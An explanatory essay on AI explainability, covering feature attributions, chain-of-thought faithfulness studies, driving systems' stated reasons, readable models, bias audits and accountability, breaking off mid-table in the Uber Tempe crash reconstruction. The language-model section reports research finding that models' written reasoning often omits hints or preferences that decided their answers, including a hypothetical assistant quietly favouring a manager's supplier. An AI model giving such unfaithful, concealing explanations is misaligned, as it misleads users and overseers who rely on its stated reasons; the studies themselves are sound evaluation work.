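A counterfactual explanation describes how changing an input would change the decision. Suppose the utility replaces every main that scores above 40. An engineer changes only this main's installation date, from 1955 to 1990, runs the model again and gets a score of 25. The engineer can then say that a main laid in 1990 would not be on the list, and anyone with access to the model can confirm it. However, this doesn't show how much age mattered compared with soil. If sandy soil would also have brought the score below 40, the utility has two true counterfactuals and must choose which to give.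 Both describe only the model, so neither shows that the main would last longer in sand.

### Why attribution methods disagree

Shapley's formula needs the score with age missing, but most models need a value for every input. The software therefore substitutes ages from other mains, and there are two common ways to do this.

Suppose half the utility's mains are old and half are new. All the old ones lie in clay and all the new ones in sand. A simple model scores old mains 60 and new mains 20, and doesn't use soil. An old main in clay therefore scores 20 points above the average of 40. If the software fills gaps with values from the whole network, age gets all 20 points and soil gets none. If it uses only mains that match the inputs it already has, age and soil get 10 points each, because clay soil implies an old main.

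Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Filling gaps with values from the whole network shows which inputs the model uses, although it does so partly by scoring new mains in clay, which don't exist. Filling them with values from matching mains shows how much each fact would help someone guess the score. An engineer who mistakes the second result for the first will believe that the model relies on soil.

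Another method credits each input with the amount the score falls when that input is removed. In the first example, age gets 40 points and soil gets 30, for a total of 70, although the score rose by only 50. LIME, another popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for them, so its results depend on how large the alterations are. An explanation that gives percentages should therefore name the method used to calculate them, and engineers should not treat small differences between the inputs' percentages as meaningful.

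### Testing an attribution

To test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, a tester can alter the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and check that this moves the score more than altering other inputs does. Asking experts which explanation looks right doesn't test faithfulness, because a false explanation can be plausible. Altering inputs is easy, but it can produce impossible cases, such as a plastic main from 1900, for which the model's output means very little.

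Engineers can also test an explanation method by training a model on invented records that follow a rule they chose. If the rule ignores soil, and they confirm that the model ignores it too, an explanation that credits soil is wrong about how the model works. A method that passes this test could still do badly on a real model with a more complicated rule. For a neural network, testers can scramble the weights and run the explanation method again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't have been describing what the network learned.

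### Reasons that language models write

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Many also write out a long "chain of thought" before they answer. An engineer who asks one to size a foundation may get a page of reasoning that reads like a colleague's notes. But the model generates that reasoning the same way it generates the answer, and the reasoning may leave out something that determined the answer.

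Researchers often test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the answer changes to B, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, two leading models at the time.

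In *Lie to Me*, Richard Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and a model's training predicted its rate better than its size did. When the hint was that the user favoured a particular answer, the reasoning acknowledged it only 53.9 per cent of the time. This is worrying for an engineer who mentions a preferred design before asking for advice.

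The figures also depend on the method used to judge whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models in such tests are therefore weak evidence that the models really differ.

Users often see only the final answer, which is less informative than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 models. In 55.4 per cent of these cases the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the answer did not, and in 11.8 per cent neither did. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence about two thirds of the time.

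An assistant may also pick up preferences from files it retrieves. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, such as emails. The information either stated the preference or implied it. When an answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to record the decision to follow it if the information came through a tool rather than the user's message, and also if the preference was implied rather than stated. An assistant that reads a project's emails before recommending a pipe material could therefore favor a manager's preferred supplier and give only technical reasons.

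*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's stated reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and reports that some hints appeared much more often when models had more attempts. People's explanations are incomplete too, but an omission is a serious fault when the missing item decided the answer, as it did in these experiments. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so testers should not draw conclusions from a single run.

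Even complete reasoning may not show which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small language models solve mathematics problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step to see how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, a step about the position of one point raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent, while a similar-looking step about checking the problem setup made no difference. Other language models that read the reasoning were only partly able to identify the important steps. A step with no measured effect may still have been useful, because the model could make the same point in other words after a restart.

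### Stated reasons can still be useful

Imperfect reasons may still help someone predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A model might judge whether a patient had heart disease and explain its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The measure was the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

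gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the predictions were right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent over 7,000 pairs of cases. The model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that the model's own explanations contain some information about how it decides, not just plausible reasons that any capable model could invent.

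Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictions were wrong. In one case GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' sexes, it chose to swerve. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors like this, which affect a model's decisions but are missing from its explanations.

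Mayne and colleagues used language models instead of people to make the predictions, so the gains for engineers could be larger or smaller. Engineers can still treat stated reasons as claims to check. If an assistant recommends a wider main because of peak demand, the engineer can halve the demand, ask again in a new conversation, and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Does a car's stated reason cause its action?

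Some experimental driving systems write a reason, such as "slow down for the pedestrian", and then produce a path for the car. *NaviDriveVLM* (2026) notes that most earlier systems used reasoning mainly as an additional explanation, and proposes making it a separate step that guides the planning. But even when the reason comes first, the path may not depend on it.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four driving systems by editing their stated reasons, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", while keeping the camera images the same. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording from that of each edit and compared what remained with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked whether the systems' unedited paths ended on the side given in the stated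 reason.

| System | Path change from rewriting the decision, as a share of the change from blanking the cameras | Path change from deleting the reason, on the same scale | Unedited path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 8% | 19% | 187 of 202 scenes |
| ORION | None detectable | 7% | Too few scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | Almost none | 71 of 155 scenes |

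The percentages come from average distances between paths. AutoVLA and ORION drove through different scenes from the two Alpamayo systems, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

AutoVLA's stated direction matched its path 93 per cent of the time, yet changing the stated decision had less effect than deleting the text. The reason and the path probably both come from the same reading of the scene. The stated reasons are therefore fairly good predictions of where the car will go, but poor evidence of why it goes there. A test that only checks whether an explanation agrees with the action can miss this problem.

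Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the meaning of its reasons. Changing the meaning had 19 per cent of the effect of blanking every camera, which is not trivial because blanking every camera is a drastic change. It moved the end of the path about two metres more than rewording did, which could put a car in the wrong lane. But the side stated in the reason matched the path no more often than chance. The measure may explain part of the mismatch, because a car that nudges left around a truck on a road that bends right can still end up to the right of where it started.

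Manalu and colleagues also erased objects from the camera images, such as a truck that a system had given as its reason. The new reasons no longer mentioned the erased objects, which shows that the text depends on the scene. However, the new path did not always match the new reason.

Knowing what matters in a scene also seems to be separate from planning well. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models, 10 of them built for driving, could identify which things around a car affected it and what would happen if they changed. For example, a green light might be the reason the car is moving, while a parked van has no effect on it. The best model got 70.6 per cent of the questions right, and four did worse than guessing. The models' scores were not statistically related to how well they predicted paths in altered scenes, though a modest relationship would be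 hard to detect with so few models. Results from *GridDriver* (2026), a system that researchers ran on a real vehicle, were similar. Editing its language influenced its plans, but its reasoning was not always consistent.

### Building the reason into the decision

Engineers can also design a system so that it has to use the explanation to make its decision. Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the driverless car company Motional described one such design, CW-Net, in *Nature* in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the design inserts a module in the middle of the neural network that plans the car's path. The module converts the network's internal signals into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner has to use those concepts to choose a path. The car displays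 the same concepts to the person behind the wheel.

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test in which the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. Although this explanation was wrong about the road, it was useful for finding the fault because it accurately showed what the planner was responding to.

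In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist, apparently as it should, but the display showed little activity for "close to cyclist". The planner was not taking the cyclist into account, and a backup braking system had stopped the car. The display gave the safety driver good reason to be more careful, but it covered only the planner, so it took further analysis to identify the backup brakes as the cause. An explanation can be faithful to one component and still not explain what the whole car did, the problem Winikoff raised about explaining autonomous systems.

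Tomov, who works at Motional and helped lead the research, says adding CW-Net changed driving performance by less than 1 per cent in comparisons with leading algorithms. But the planner was an earlier experimental version with known gaps. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the module sometimes misidentified concepts, and that the researchers call it a proof of concept, tested with few scenarios and one type of planner. The researchers have shown that it helps people predict what the car will do, but not that it prevents crashes.

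### Rudin's case for readable models

CW-Net's explanations are faithful because they are part of the planner. Cynthia Rudin has long argued for a similar approach to important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she says engineers should use interpretable models for such decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasons that a completely faithful post-hoc explanation would equal the model and make the original unnecessary, while any less faithful explanation must be wrong somewhere.

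Suppose a simple formula meant to explain the pipe model matches its decisions for 95 per cent of 20,000 mains. The formula is wrong about the other 1,000. It may also match the model on many of the 19,000 for the wrong reason, since a formula based on soil can reproduce decisions based on age wherever old mains lie in clay. Either kind of error could mislead the utility's engineers.

A readable model can also reveal mistakes in the data. An engineer who sees that clay lowers the predicted risk can ask why, find that someone mislabelled part of the soil map, and correct the map. The corrected model may predict better than an opaque one that learned from the error. So comparing accuracy on the original records can underestimate how well a readable model will predict in use.

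Rudin also disputes that readability usually costs accuracy. When records are limited and noisy, many models predict about equally well, and at least one may be simple. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial that Rudin co-wrote, criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build an interpretable model. It says that for high-stakes decisions they should always aim for one as accurate as the black box, and that it is unclear whether a black box is ever necessary.

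The claim about complete faithfulness applies only to an explanation of everything the model does, but many people want an explanation of one decision. The statement that a main laid in 1990 would have scored 25 is entirely true of the pipe model, although it describes only one of the model's outputs. Rudin could fairly reply that people tend to generalise from such statements, for example by assuming that age matters as much for every main. A faithful explanation of one decision does not support these broader conclusions.

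### Tables, images and language

The case for readable models is strongest when the data are tables of records, because each column already means something to an engineer. In the Swedish pipe study, the random forest predicted only slightly better than the readable logistic regression, and the test was too small to show whether the difference was real.

The logistic regression was also a fairly basic readable model. Its fixed weights can't represent the extra damage clay does to old iron unless someone adds a term for the combination. A modeller could add a few such terms, or replace the weight for age with a curve that an engineer can inspect. The utility should compare this kind of model with the forest on its own records before accepting that a readable model has to be less accurate. It could then use the readable model for the ranking and keep the forest as a check, sending inspectors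 to mains where the two disagree strongly.

If the forest still found many more failing mains, the choice would be harder, because London's argument for putting accuracy first would apply to burst mains too. But by choosing the forest, the utility would give up the chance to find and correct a dangerous rule, as researchers did with the readable pneumonia model. Preventing a few more breaks a year might not be worth that loss. If the forest prevented far more damage and had passed good tests, the utility would do better to use it, with careful documentation and inspection, than to reject it.

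Readable models also have limits. A formula with 200 inputs is hard to understand as a whole, even if an engineer can read every term. And when a pipe's age and material nearly always go together, the modelling procedure may give most of the weight to either one without much effect on the predictions. The weights still show accurately how the model calculates its score, but an engineer can't use them to decide whether age or material makes pipes fail.

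Images are harder because the inputs are the brightness and colour of individual pixels. An inspector learns nothing from the weight for one pixel, since a crack can appear anywhere in the photograph. Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace opaque ones, and CW-Net gives some support for this because it makes part of a vision-based decision readable with little effect on driving performance. But CW-Net still relies on an opaque network to recognise the concepts, so it doesn't show that engineers can do without opaque models.

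For open-ended language tasks, engineers have no readable model of comparable ability. For structured problems, they can sometimes have a language model write a program that produces the answer, as in the Faithful CoT method Young describes. If an engineer asks for the bending moment in a six-metre beam, for example, the program would contain *wL*²/8 and the values used for the load and span, so the engineer could see whether the model misread the question. The method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into code, such as summarising forty years of inspection reports.

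Requiring engineers to use only readable models would therefore exclude many tools for finding cracks in photographs and searching documents. That would be a major loss when people can check much of the output directly. The requirement makes much more sense as a default for decisions based on data in tables, where a developer who wants to use an opaque model should have to show that a serious attempt at a readable one did worse.

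### A readable decision over learned perception

A compromise for images is to let a neural network recognise things and a readable rule decide what to do about them. One way to build this is a concept bottleneck, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) describes as an added layer that forces a network to predict from concepts people chose in advance. LLNL contrasts it with sparse autoencoders, which search a network's internal signals for features, such as a cat's whiskers or paws. They can find features nobody thought to specify, but finding a feature does not by itself show that the network's decision depended on it.

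For the concrete bridge, a network could measure the cracks in each photograph, and a written rule could require an inspection whenever a crack is wider than 0.3 millimetres. Suppose the network mistakes a shadow for a 0.5-millimetre crack. The inspector can see from the photograph that the measurement was wrong and that the rule was applied correctly. If a single network had turned the photograph directly into a priority score, the inspector would know only that the score looked too high.

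The rule can act only on what the network reports, so it cannot account for a crack the network misses. The design also fails if the list of concepts is incomplete. A bridge with narrow cracks but rust stains spreading from the reinforcement would get a low priority if the list left out rust. Adding concepts helps, but a model with a long list becomes as hard to read as any other large model.

A concept may also carry more information than its name suggests. If a learned layer uses the exact value of "close to cyclist", training may make small differences in that value encode something else, such as wet roads. The display would then show a real cause of the decision under a misleading name. A written rule with a fixed threshold is less prone to this because it treats every value above the threshold alike.

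A written rule could stop the delivery robot whenever its vision software reported an obstacle too close. The explanation "obstacle 0.8 metres ahead" would then be faithful to the decision even if the obstacle was only a shadow. Before release, engineers could test whether the report causes the stop by removing it in a simulator while leaving the camera image unchanged. If the robot still stopped, something other than the stated reason would be causing it to stop.

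## Do explanations reveal bias?

Explanations can reveal bias when a model directly uses something it should not, such as an applicant's sex. They are much less likely to reveal bias that comes from the training data or from what the developers chose to predict. Engineers mostly find this bias by comparing a system's errors across groups, and explanations can then help them work out the cause.

The claim that explanations expose unfairness is very common. Developers must identify a bias before they can correct it, and for this reason *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concludes that explainability strongly supports fairness. Explanations could also help people affected by a decision object to improper reasons for it. According to *Beyond XAI* (2023), 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that discuss explainability also discuss fairness. But *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of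 Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles on the subject and found many of the claims vague about which kind of fairness an explanation would improve, and how.

Some of those articles call a model fair if it does not use a protected characteristic such as race, and an explanation may be able to show whether it does. Other researchers compare a model's results across different groups. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, as the water utility's model could.

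### Two districts

Suppose 100 pipes are about to fail in each of two districts, Northside and Southside. Northside residents have reported leaks on 80 of theirs. Southside residents, who have learned that complaints achieve little, have reported leaks on only 40. All the reports are correct, and the model flags every pipe with a reported leak and no others.

An engineer who asks about any flagged pipe gets the explanation "flagged because of leak reports", which is true in both districts. The district is not an input to the model, so a feature attribution assigns it no importance. Changing a pipe's recorded district would not change the output either.

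| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Pipes about to fail | 100 | 100 |
| Reported by residents and flagged by the model | 80 | 40 |
| Missed by the model | 20 | 60 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 60% |

The miss rates reveal the problem at once, but the utility can't calculate them from its own records, which contain only reported leaks. In those records, the model has caught 80 out of 80 leaks in one district and 40 out of 40 in the other. The difference between 80 flags and 40 might have an innocent cause, such as newer pipes in Southside. To find out, the utility has to inspect a random sample of pipes with no reported leaks.

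If each district has 1,000 pipes, the model left 920 unflagged in Northside and 960 in Southside. Inspecting 400 of these in each district should turn up about 9 failing pipes in Northside and 25 in Southside, which implies roughly 20 and 60 missed pipes in total. With only 100 inspections in each, the engineer would expect about 2 and 6, a difference that could easily be chance. The utility may save money by listening for leaks instead of digging, if the equipment works equally well on both districts' pipes.

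The explanation becomes useful once the engineer knows about the gap. Every flag came from a leak report, so the engineer should look at how the utility gets its reports. If the explanations had shown that soil drove the flags, the engineer would have checked the soil map first. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *From Explaining to Diagnosing* that people using explanations to find bias need to know whether it comes from the system or reflects inequality in society, because the remedies differ. Retraining the pipe model on the same reports would not help. The utility needs other evidence about Southside's pipes, and residents there need a reason to start reporting leaks again.

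It might even help to tell the model which district each pipe is in. The inspections would show that an unreported pipe in Southside is almost three times as likely to be failing as one in Northside, and a model that learned this could rank Southside's pipes higher. Its explanations would then mention the district, and anyone who objected to that would be objecting to the fairer model. Deck and colleagues give a similar example from college admissions. Only some students can afford to retake a standardised test, so the same score may mean different things in different groups, and a model that ignores the groups may treat some students unfairly.

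### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one that affected millions of people. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score and had more signs of uncontrolled illness.

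The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that as a measure of need. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

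Even a perfectly faithful explanation of one patient's score would have shown only which facts raised or lowered the predicted cost, not that cost was the wrong thing to predict. The researchers discovered the disparity because they had a separate measure of illness, just as the utility needs inspections that don't depend on residents' reports. A plain statement that the algorithm predicted costs might still have made an alert doctor suspicious, and it explained the disparity once the audit had found it.

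### The pedestrians that detectors miss

Bias in a physical system can injure people. A robot or car has to detect pedestrians to avoid them, and *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported that the leading detectors of the time did clearly worse on children. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images. The images had no labels for age or gender, so two people independently marked each pedestrian as a child or an adult and as male or female.

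On average, the detectors' miss rate was 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The overall gaps between men and women (1.2 points) and between people with lighter and darker skin (0.4 points) were small, but at night the detectors missed significantly more women than men.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of the newer YOLOv12, for bias related to posture, using about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were biased against people seen from the side, which is how someone crossing the road usually appears from a car. The detector with the lowest overall miss rate also had the smallest gaps between groups, so here engineers would not have had to give up accuracy for fairness.

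Both teams tested detectors on single images. A vehicle's camera captures the same person in many frames, and the vehicle may have other sensors, so these figures don't give its chance of hitting a child. But they show that a good overall miss rate can hide a much worse one for one group. The delivery robot's 3,000 trials without a miss could therefore mislead its maker. If only 60 of them involved children, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 5 per cent on the miss rate for children, against 0.1 per cent overall.

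Explanations would have done little to reveal these gaps. An explanation might highlight the parts of an image that made a detector report a pedestrian, but a detector that misses a child reports nothing, so nobody has a reason to ask for an explanation. An engineer can ask why it reported nothing at that spot only after someone has noticed the child there. The same problem applies to the pipes that the model never flagged.

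### Experiments on noticing and correcting bias

People might still use explanations to catch unfair recommendations one at a time. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 350 people who judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers deliberately trained biased models. Among the applicants shown to participants, these models predicted repayment for 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. One model used the applicant's gender, and others used the applicant's university, a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

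Explanations helped participants notice the model's bias when it used gender, but not when it used university. In both cases, participants who saw explanations approved fewer women than those who did not. Even participants who recognised that the model was unfair tended to go along with it.

Goyal and colleagues then told participants about the measured bias and, in some groups, which universities were associated with women. For the models that used university, these disclosures made people's decisions fairer only if they also had explanations. Participants learned from the measured gap that something was wrong, and from the explanations which applicants it affected. This is good evidence for using disclosures and explanations together.

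Reactions also depend on whether an explanation looks improper. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to decide from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. Two models gave identical recommendations, with errors that followed gender stereotypes. One model's explanations highlighted gendered words, and the other's highlighted job-related words. People who saw the gendered words overrode the model more often (by 4.5 percentage points, according to Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*), and their errors became more even between men and women. People who saw the job-related words made more errors that fitted the stereotypes. Neither kind of explanation helped people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

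In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), participants acted as hiring managers with help from an AI that favoured one gender. When the candidates were about equally qualified, participants followed the AI 70 per cent of the time, and only 8 of the 294 noticed the bias. When they later chose without the AI, those who had seen no explanations favoured the same gender as the AI had. Those who had seen counterfactual explanations favoured the other, so the explanations reversed the bias rather than correcting it.

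*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports that people who received the most explanatory information about an unfair model were the most likely to call it fair and the least likely to identify what was unfair about it. They also trusted the model more than those who received the least information. The length and professional look of an explanation may reassure people even when they find nothing reassuring in its content.

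*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. In the study, 48 people decided whether to grant or deny parole. They decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was and against whom. The researchers measured how much each person's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates. The last column below gives the calculated average gap that chance alone would produce in someone who was right 60 per cent of the time for both groups. The calculation uses 60 per cent because that was about the participants' overall accuracy.

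| | Decisions per person | Average gap in accuracy | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| With the AI's recommendation | 16 | 17 points | 19 points |
| With the recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues concluded that the charts made decisions significantly fairer. They say a simulation before the study showed that the unequal numbers of decisions did not matter. But the calculation suggests the unequal numbers could account for the whole improvement, because gaps shrink as people make more decisions. The AI was also simulated, and its charts came from random numbers. Given what Goyal and colleagues found, showing people a measured bias is still promising, but it needs a test with equal numbers of decisions.

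Some people would rather not know about bias. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports a lending experiment in which participants were more likely to override the AI when explanations revealed that it penalised women or borrowers who were not white. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when Chan described them as purely financial, which suggests that they did not want to learn about discrimination. If an organisation makes explanations optional, staff with sales targets might therefore seldom open them.

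All these experiments assume that whoever supplies the explanations is honest, but Deck and colleagues warn that a company can produce explanations that hide a model's use of a protected characteristic.

### What an audit cannot tell one person

Defenders of explanations can reply that an audit measures a disparity between groups but does not show whether the system wronged a particular person. Southside's 60 per cent miss rate means the district gets worse service, but a resident whose street flooded can't tell from it whether the model missed their pipe or a contractor was slow to replace it. The model also missed 20 pipes in Northside, and the people those pipes serve have a complaint even though their district did comparatively well.

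An explanation of the resident's own case may reveal a mistake that a comparison of districts would miss. Suppose the utility says that the model did not flag the pipe because nobody had reported a leak, but the resident has an email acknowledging their report. The resident can then prove that the utility made a mistake. Individual explanations can also help people whose group is too small to audit, or whom nobody thought of as a group. These are good reasons to have them, and the law already requires them in some cases, such as refused loans.

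The reply works less well for discrimination than for mistakes in someone's record. If a resident of Southside asks whether the model would have flagged the same pipe in Northside, the truthful answer is no, because the model does not use the district. The resident was still worse off for living where people had given up reporting leaks, but only the audit would show how much difference that made.

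Each explanation can also look proper while the decisions together follow an improper pattern. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes a test in which researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one applicant, citing a high debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion in either case. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. A rejected applicant who saw only their own explanation would have had no reason to suspect this pattern.

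But an investigator can use the same method for one person, by changing only the suspected characteristic in that person's application and running the model again several times. If the decision consistently changes with that characteristic, this is much better evidence of discrimination than anything in the model's stated reasons. The method can't detect a proxy that the investigator leaves unchanged, so the investigator would also have to vary details such as the applicant's university.

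### What engineers should do

The most important work comes at data collection, because later checks depend on it. Engineers should ask who creates each record, whose problems go unrecorded, and whether they are predicting what they care about or only a convenient stand-in, such as healthcare costs in place of illness. The utility should set aside money for random inspections in every district before it trains the model. It should also record each pipe's district for auditing, even if the model never uses it. Records of people's race or religion are sensitive, so an organisation may do better to let a separate auditor hold them.

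Before testing, engineers should decide which errors matter most and how large a gap between groups they would accept. For pipes and pedestrians the worst error is usually a miss, while for software that accuses people of fraud it may be a false alarm. The test needs enough cases from each group to detect a gap of that size. Engineers can then use explanations to investigate the errors, correct the cause and measure the gap again, but they should not let a reassuring explanation replace the measurement. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that post-hoc methods can't reliably certify a model as fair when the user can see only the model's inputs and outputs.

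Once a system is in use, someone has to monitor rates across groups as well as individual cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a hiring example in which a manager judges whether the AI's assessment of each applicant is adequate to use, a technician monitors fairness measures for whole groups, and compliance officers assess reported problems. This division is sensible because a manager who sees one applicant at a time can't easily notice a difference in rates. The manager's review may still help. In recruitment data analysed in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), the candidates recruiters picked from an AI's recommendations were a fairer selection by gender than the recommendations themselves.

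Software can also enforce a limit. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes "fairness shields", programs that monitor a series of decisions and change as few as necessary to keep the gap between groups within a chosen limit. But a shield can control only a gap it can measure. If it relied on the utility's leak reports, it would find no missed pipes in either district and change nothing.

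The utility should therefore continue inspecting a random sample of unflagged pipes every year. Otherwise the model will keep sending crews mostly to Northside, the failing pipes they dig up there will enter the records, and next year's model, trained on those records, will again predict that pipes fail mostly in Northside.

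## Do explanations settle who answers for a failure?

An explanation can show what caused a failure, but it does not establish who must answer for it. Responsibility depends on what each person and organisation should have done, and people who agree about the cause can still disagree about that. Suppose the pipe model ranked a main low because an old soil map was wrong, and the main burst and flooded a hospital. Even a complete explanation of the ranking would leave open whether the mapmaker, the model's developer, the engineer who sealed the plan or the managers who cut the inspection budget should answer for the flood.

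Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, review how different fields define accountability and describe a widely used way of dividing it into phases. Someone first gives an account of what they did, then answers questions about it, and finally faces a judgement, which may bring a penalty or an order to put things right. An explanation provides the account and helps answer the questions, but the judgement also needs a standard to compare the conduct with, such as a safety law or a professional code.

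Courts apply such standards when an injured person sues. According to Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, the person usually has to prove that the harm was caused by a defect, if suing the producer, or by a breach of duty, if suing a user. A court may therefore want to know how often the whole fleet fails and what the producer told users about stepping in, as well as why the machine acted as it did. Buiten and colleagues add that a court can sometimes assign liability without knowing exactly what happened, for example by asking whether the producer tested the system adequately for its surroundings.

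### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible. Roughly, the argument is:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns from experience can come to behave in ways that its makers could not predict and its operators cannot control.
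3. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm it does.
4. Society must either give up such machines or accept this "responsibility gap".

Explaining an accident afterwards does not close the gap, because the argument concerns what people could know and control beforehand.

Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many people contribute to a failure, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. In the case of the flooded hospital, everyone involved contributed something, but perhaps nobody did enough wrong to deserve the whole blame. A better explanation may even worsen this problem by revealing more contributors.

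A common reply to both problems is that an organisation chose to deploy the system. Nobody at the utility could have predicted how the model would rank that particular main. But the managers knew that the model would sometimes be wrong, and they can answer for how many low-ranked mains they decided to inspect. Buiten and colleagues similarly argue that producers should have to explain how they dealt with AI's unpredictability, and should not escape liability by saying that nobody knows what it will do.

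The reply is convincing when the organisation could foresee the general kind of failure, as a utility can with burst mains. It is weaker when nobody could reasonably have expected it. The law can still make the organisation pay for the harm, but that doesn't show the organisation was to blame. The reply also doesn't identify who inside the organisation should answer for the failure, so the problem of many hands returns at that level.

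People often blame the human operators when an automated system fails, even if the operators had limited control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish found this pattern in accidents including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. The delivery robot's remote staff could be in this position if one person has to watch a dozen robots.

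### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

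| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere or along the next lane, alternating | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | None |
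| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
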